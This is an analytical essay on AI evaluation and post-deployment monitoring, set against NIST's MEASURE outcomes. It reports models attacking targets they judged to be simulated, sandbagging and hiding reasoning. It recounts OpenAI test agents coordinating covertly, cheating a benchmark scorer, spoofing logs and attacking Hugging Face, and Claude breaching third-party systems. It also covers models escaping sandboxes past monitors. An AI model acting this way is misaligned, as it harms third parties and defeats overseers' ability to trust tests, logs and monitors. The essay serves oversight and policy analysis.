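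In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulated copies. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

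That seems right, and it means that when a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour of how it will act elsewhere. The model may behave well only because it suspects a test. Bad behaviour can't be dismissed on the same grounds, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation will act the same way towards real people.

XenoSpectrum reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because of test awareness. Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested too, so awareness alone doesn't explain the improvement well. But training could have taught the newer models to behave well specifically when they suspect a test.

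Anthropic permits Claude to notice tests but wants it to act the same way regardless. If a model did this reliably, its awareness of tests wouldn't matter. cheema criticises the company for publishing little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect that awareness has on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An evaluator could estimate this effect by writing each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic data. If a model misbehaved in 2% of 400 obvious tests and 5% of 400 realistic ones, the difference would be about 2.3 times its standard error. However, a capable model may recognise the realistic version as a test too, which would make the measured effect too small.

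### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that relies on a low score to show that its model can't plan a cyberattack would then release a model that can. More elicitation helps when a model needs better tools or a clearer prompt, but it may not help when the model is sandbagging.

Sandbagging is hard to tell from ordinary failure. Evaluators can see a refusal, but a wrong answer gets the same mark whether it comes from ignorance, a broken tool or a deliberate error. They can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model solving hard programming problems but failing easy ones that involve security. They can also search the model's reasoning for a plan to fail, but this works only if the model has to write the plan down.

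Models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. UK AISI measured this with mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested had got beyond about six minutes, 凤凰网 reports. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These capabilities mean that a model could plan a wrong answer without leaving much trace, but the tests did not measure how often any model does so. UK AISI published no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

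Testing directly for sandbagging can alert a model that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that some of the clearest cases of awareness in Mythos Preview came from scenarios in which Anthropic told the model it was being assessed for sandbagging. A model that does its best when told this may still underperform when it isn't told.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that harm from sandbagging spread thinly over many tasks is likely to be mitigated. The limitations it lists include that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more prevalent, than the company believes.

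An agent that knows it is being tested does not necessarily underperform or behave well. In the most serious incident of the summer, agents working on an evaluation took extraordinary measures to raise their scores.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

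Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark. They then spent several days coordinating research on how to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Establishing this took an investigation even though the transcripts were available, and 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

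Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and focused on 7 to 13 July, according to the opening statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment. The statement says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation is much better evidence than a company's own account, but three people can't have checked everything that 1,200 agents did in six days of work.

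Even a realistic test of single agents can miss behaviour that appears when many agents run together. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would start an unsanctioned message board, and that others would join once it existed. A tester who watched 100 agents separately would have about a 90% chance of seeing no board started. If 1,200 agents ran together, there would be a 70% chance that at least one would start a board, and the behaviour of the rest would then change too.

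OpenAI was not required to follow NIST's framework, but the incident is a useful test of it. The table shows what the framework's relevant outcomes could have contributed.

| MEASURE outcome | What it could have contributed | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, document test sets and tools | A description of the sandboxes and the scorer for investigators | Honest logs |
| 2.3, measure performance in conditions like deployment | Little | That the agents stay inside those conditions |
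| 2.4, monitor behaviour in production | Little, because this was a test | That the danger begins at launch |
| 2.6, show that the system is safe and can fail safely | An alarm, if the safety metrics included real-time monitoring of tests | That someone had listed escape as a risk under MAP |
| 2.7, evaluate security and resilience | A score on the benchmark | That evaluating the system is itself safe |
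| 2.13, evaluate whether the testing works | An attempt to cheat the scorer and breach the sandbox beforehand | That the reviewers are about as inventive as the agents |
| 3.1, track unanticipated risks | A reason to look for links between agents | Staff who read the records in time |
| 3.3, let affected people report problems | A channel for Hugging Face to raise the alarm | That the harm has already begun |

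MEASURE 2.13 is the most likely of these outcomes to have prevented the break-in, since a team that took it seriously would have attacked its own scorer and sandboxes before running a thousand agents skilled at hacking in them. But a team could also satisfy it by meeting to discuss whether the benchmark was hard enough. MEASURE 2.6 could have shortened the incident, because it mentions real-time monitoring and response times. MEASURE 2.3 and 2.7 depend on the sandbox containing the agent. They cover what the test reveals about the agent, but not what the agent might do to the test or to anyone else.

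UK AISI had deliberately provided internet access, but boundaries failed in other tests besides OpenAI's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which an outside partner's evaluations were connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude had been told they were not. In each case, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real third party's systems.

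UK AISI later paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests before resuming most of the paused evaluations at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). NIST's centre has since published key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. These fill part of the gap left by a framework that places monitoring in production.

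### Monitoring in use

The usual response to these difficulties is to keep measuring after launch. NIST wrote in 2023 that organisations should test systems before deployment and "regularly while in operation". Under MEASURE 2.4, organisations monitor their systems. Under MEASURE 3, they also track risks that are hard to assess with present techniques (3.2) and take reports and appeals from users and affected communities (3.3). Under MANAGE 4.1, they carry out a monitoring plan that provides for overrides and incident response.

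Monitoring has advantages over testing. The retailer sees its own customers and suppliers, unusual circumstances that no scenario included, and 4,800 orders a year instead of 200.

Organisations seem to monitor AI systems after deployment less than the frameworks suggest. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper arguing for independent certification, finds post-deployment monitoring "largely absent" and says assurance work is built almost entirely around checks before release. NIST AI 800-4 describes how organisations monitor systems already in use and what they find difficult about it, based on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research, but it does not set a minimum standard.

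Missing data is among the most basic difficulties. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that information about failures and exposure (how often a system could have failed) may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the start. Anthropic's search for break-ins shows why exposure matters. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad. That lowers the rate to one in 120 million, but the lower rate is weak evidence of safety because most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

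The search was also late. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it in August, after its first scan missed the relevant transcripts. Searching old records can correct an estimate of risk, but it happens too late to stop an attack.

A real-time monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,100 alarms, of which 90 are real. At three minutes each, checking them takes a person about 500 hours. A shop could check the alarms for large payments, but would probably stop reading the others.

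Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In one experiment, they had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

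Those figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. UK AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off and told the models to escape, so the result measures their ability to evade a monitor. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

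Monitoring may also bring back the problem it was meant to solve, because an agent may act differently when it is observed. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored. A model in ordinary use may recognize that it is being monitored, or may mistake ordinary use for a test.

Developers could at least publish how well their monitors work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five indicators, including whether a model's written reasoning is faithful and how well monitors detect misbehaviour. At least one leading developer has already disclosed each indicator, so the proposal is practical. Because most disclosures rest on the developers' own evaluations, the paper also recommends a cross-company audit with deeper access.

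*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the risks of systems that a company runs only internally are hard to manage, partly because outsiders don't know about them. The Hugging Face attack came from inside a developer, before any customer was involved. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies moved quickly after the summer to contain agents, while the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

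### The June 2026 proof

On 9 June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving to a "continuous-monitor-and-update security model" for AI. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a machine can list the axioms.

A related textbook argument shows how such results work. If a fixed program, the checker, could read any agent's code and always report correctly whether that agent will ever make a forbidden payment, someone could write an agent that runs the checker on its own code. This agent would make the payment if the report is "safe" and do nothing if the report is "unsafe". Either report would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

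The textbook argument needs several assumptions:

- The checker is fixed in advance.
- It has to cover every possible agent.
- It must always give an answer, and the answer must always be right.
- The agent can run a copy of the checker, with no limit on time or memory.

Relaxing one of these conditions can remove the difficulty. A checker that can answer "not sure" need never approve a dangerous agent, though it will also block some harmless ones. A bank can reject every payment above $500 without predicting anything about the agent. NIST's theorem covers only systems that meet its own conditions, so a company should check those conditions before citing the theorem.

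An argument of this kind implies that no fixed check is complete. If the retailer repairs its checker to handle the agent that defeated it, the result is a new fixed checker, and another agent exists that will defeat that one. This is a sound reason to keep updating the checker and to distrust any vendor that offers a permanent guarantee. It doesn't imply that such agents are common, since the one in the example exists only because somebody built it to defeat the checker. It also doesn't imply that monitoring will succeed, because a monitor is also a program with gaps of its own, and the proof doesn't guarantee that an update will arrive before the damage.

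### Recording what nobody can measure

If models may recognise tests and evade monitors, and guarantees may be impossible, a framework could reasonably ask only for honest records. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. The best argument for this is that a misleading number can be worse than none. A developer required to report a sandbagging rate might run a test its model easily recognises, get 0%, and give false reassurance.

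Records can also change decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain, not because it had a new measurement of the risk.

Anthropic nevertheless released the models. Anthropic itself had written the record, chosen the wording and judged what that wording permitted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of the November models is still "low", but describes such assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data and then forms an impression. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Outsiders cannot check how much more uncertainty would have changed "low" to "moderate", or stopped a release.

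More seriously, the risks an organisation can't measure include many of the worst ones. Wrong refunds are frequent, visible and easy to count. A coordinated escape by agents that hide their plans is rare and possibly irreversible, so it is much more likely to be listed as a risk that can't be measured. MEASURE 3.2 does little to correct this, because an organisation satisfies it by having "considered" ways of tracking such risks. A developer could test many minor risks, write one honest paragraph about the most serious one, and still satisfy both outcomes.

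Arguably, a written exception for a missing test wouldn't be enough even under the present text. MEASURE 2.6 calls for the organisation to demonstrate that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, which it can't do for a risk it hasn't measured. But 2.6 covers only risks that the organisation identified under MAP, and a company in a hurry will probably decide that the written exception is enough.

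No one could prove that a capable agent will never misbehave, so a rule shouldn't require that proof. It should instead require developers to plan for the risks they say they can't measure. For example, a developer that writes that it can't measure whether its agents would leave a sandbox should plan as though they would, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for biological weapons in 2025. For the retailer, that means keeping the bank's spending limit, at least until it has evidence that the agent doesn't split orders.

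Such a rule would also give the organisation something it can test. The retailer may be unable to estimate how often its agent will try to evade the clerk, but it can plant 100 forbidden orders among the real ones and count how many its controls stop. If the controls stop all 100, the retailer can be 95% confident that they would stop at least 97% of similar orders.
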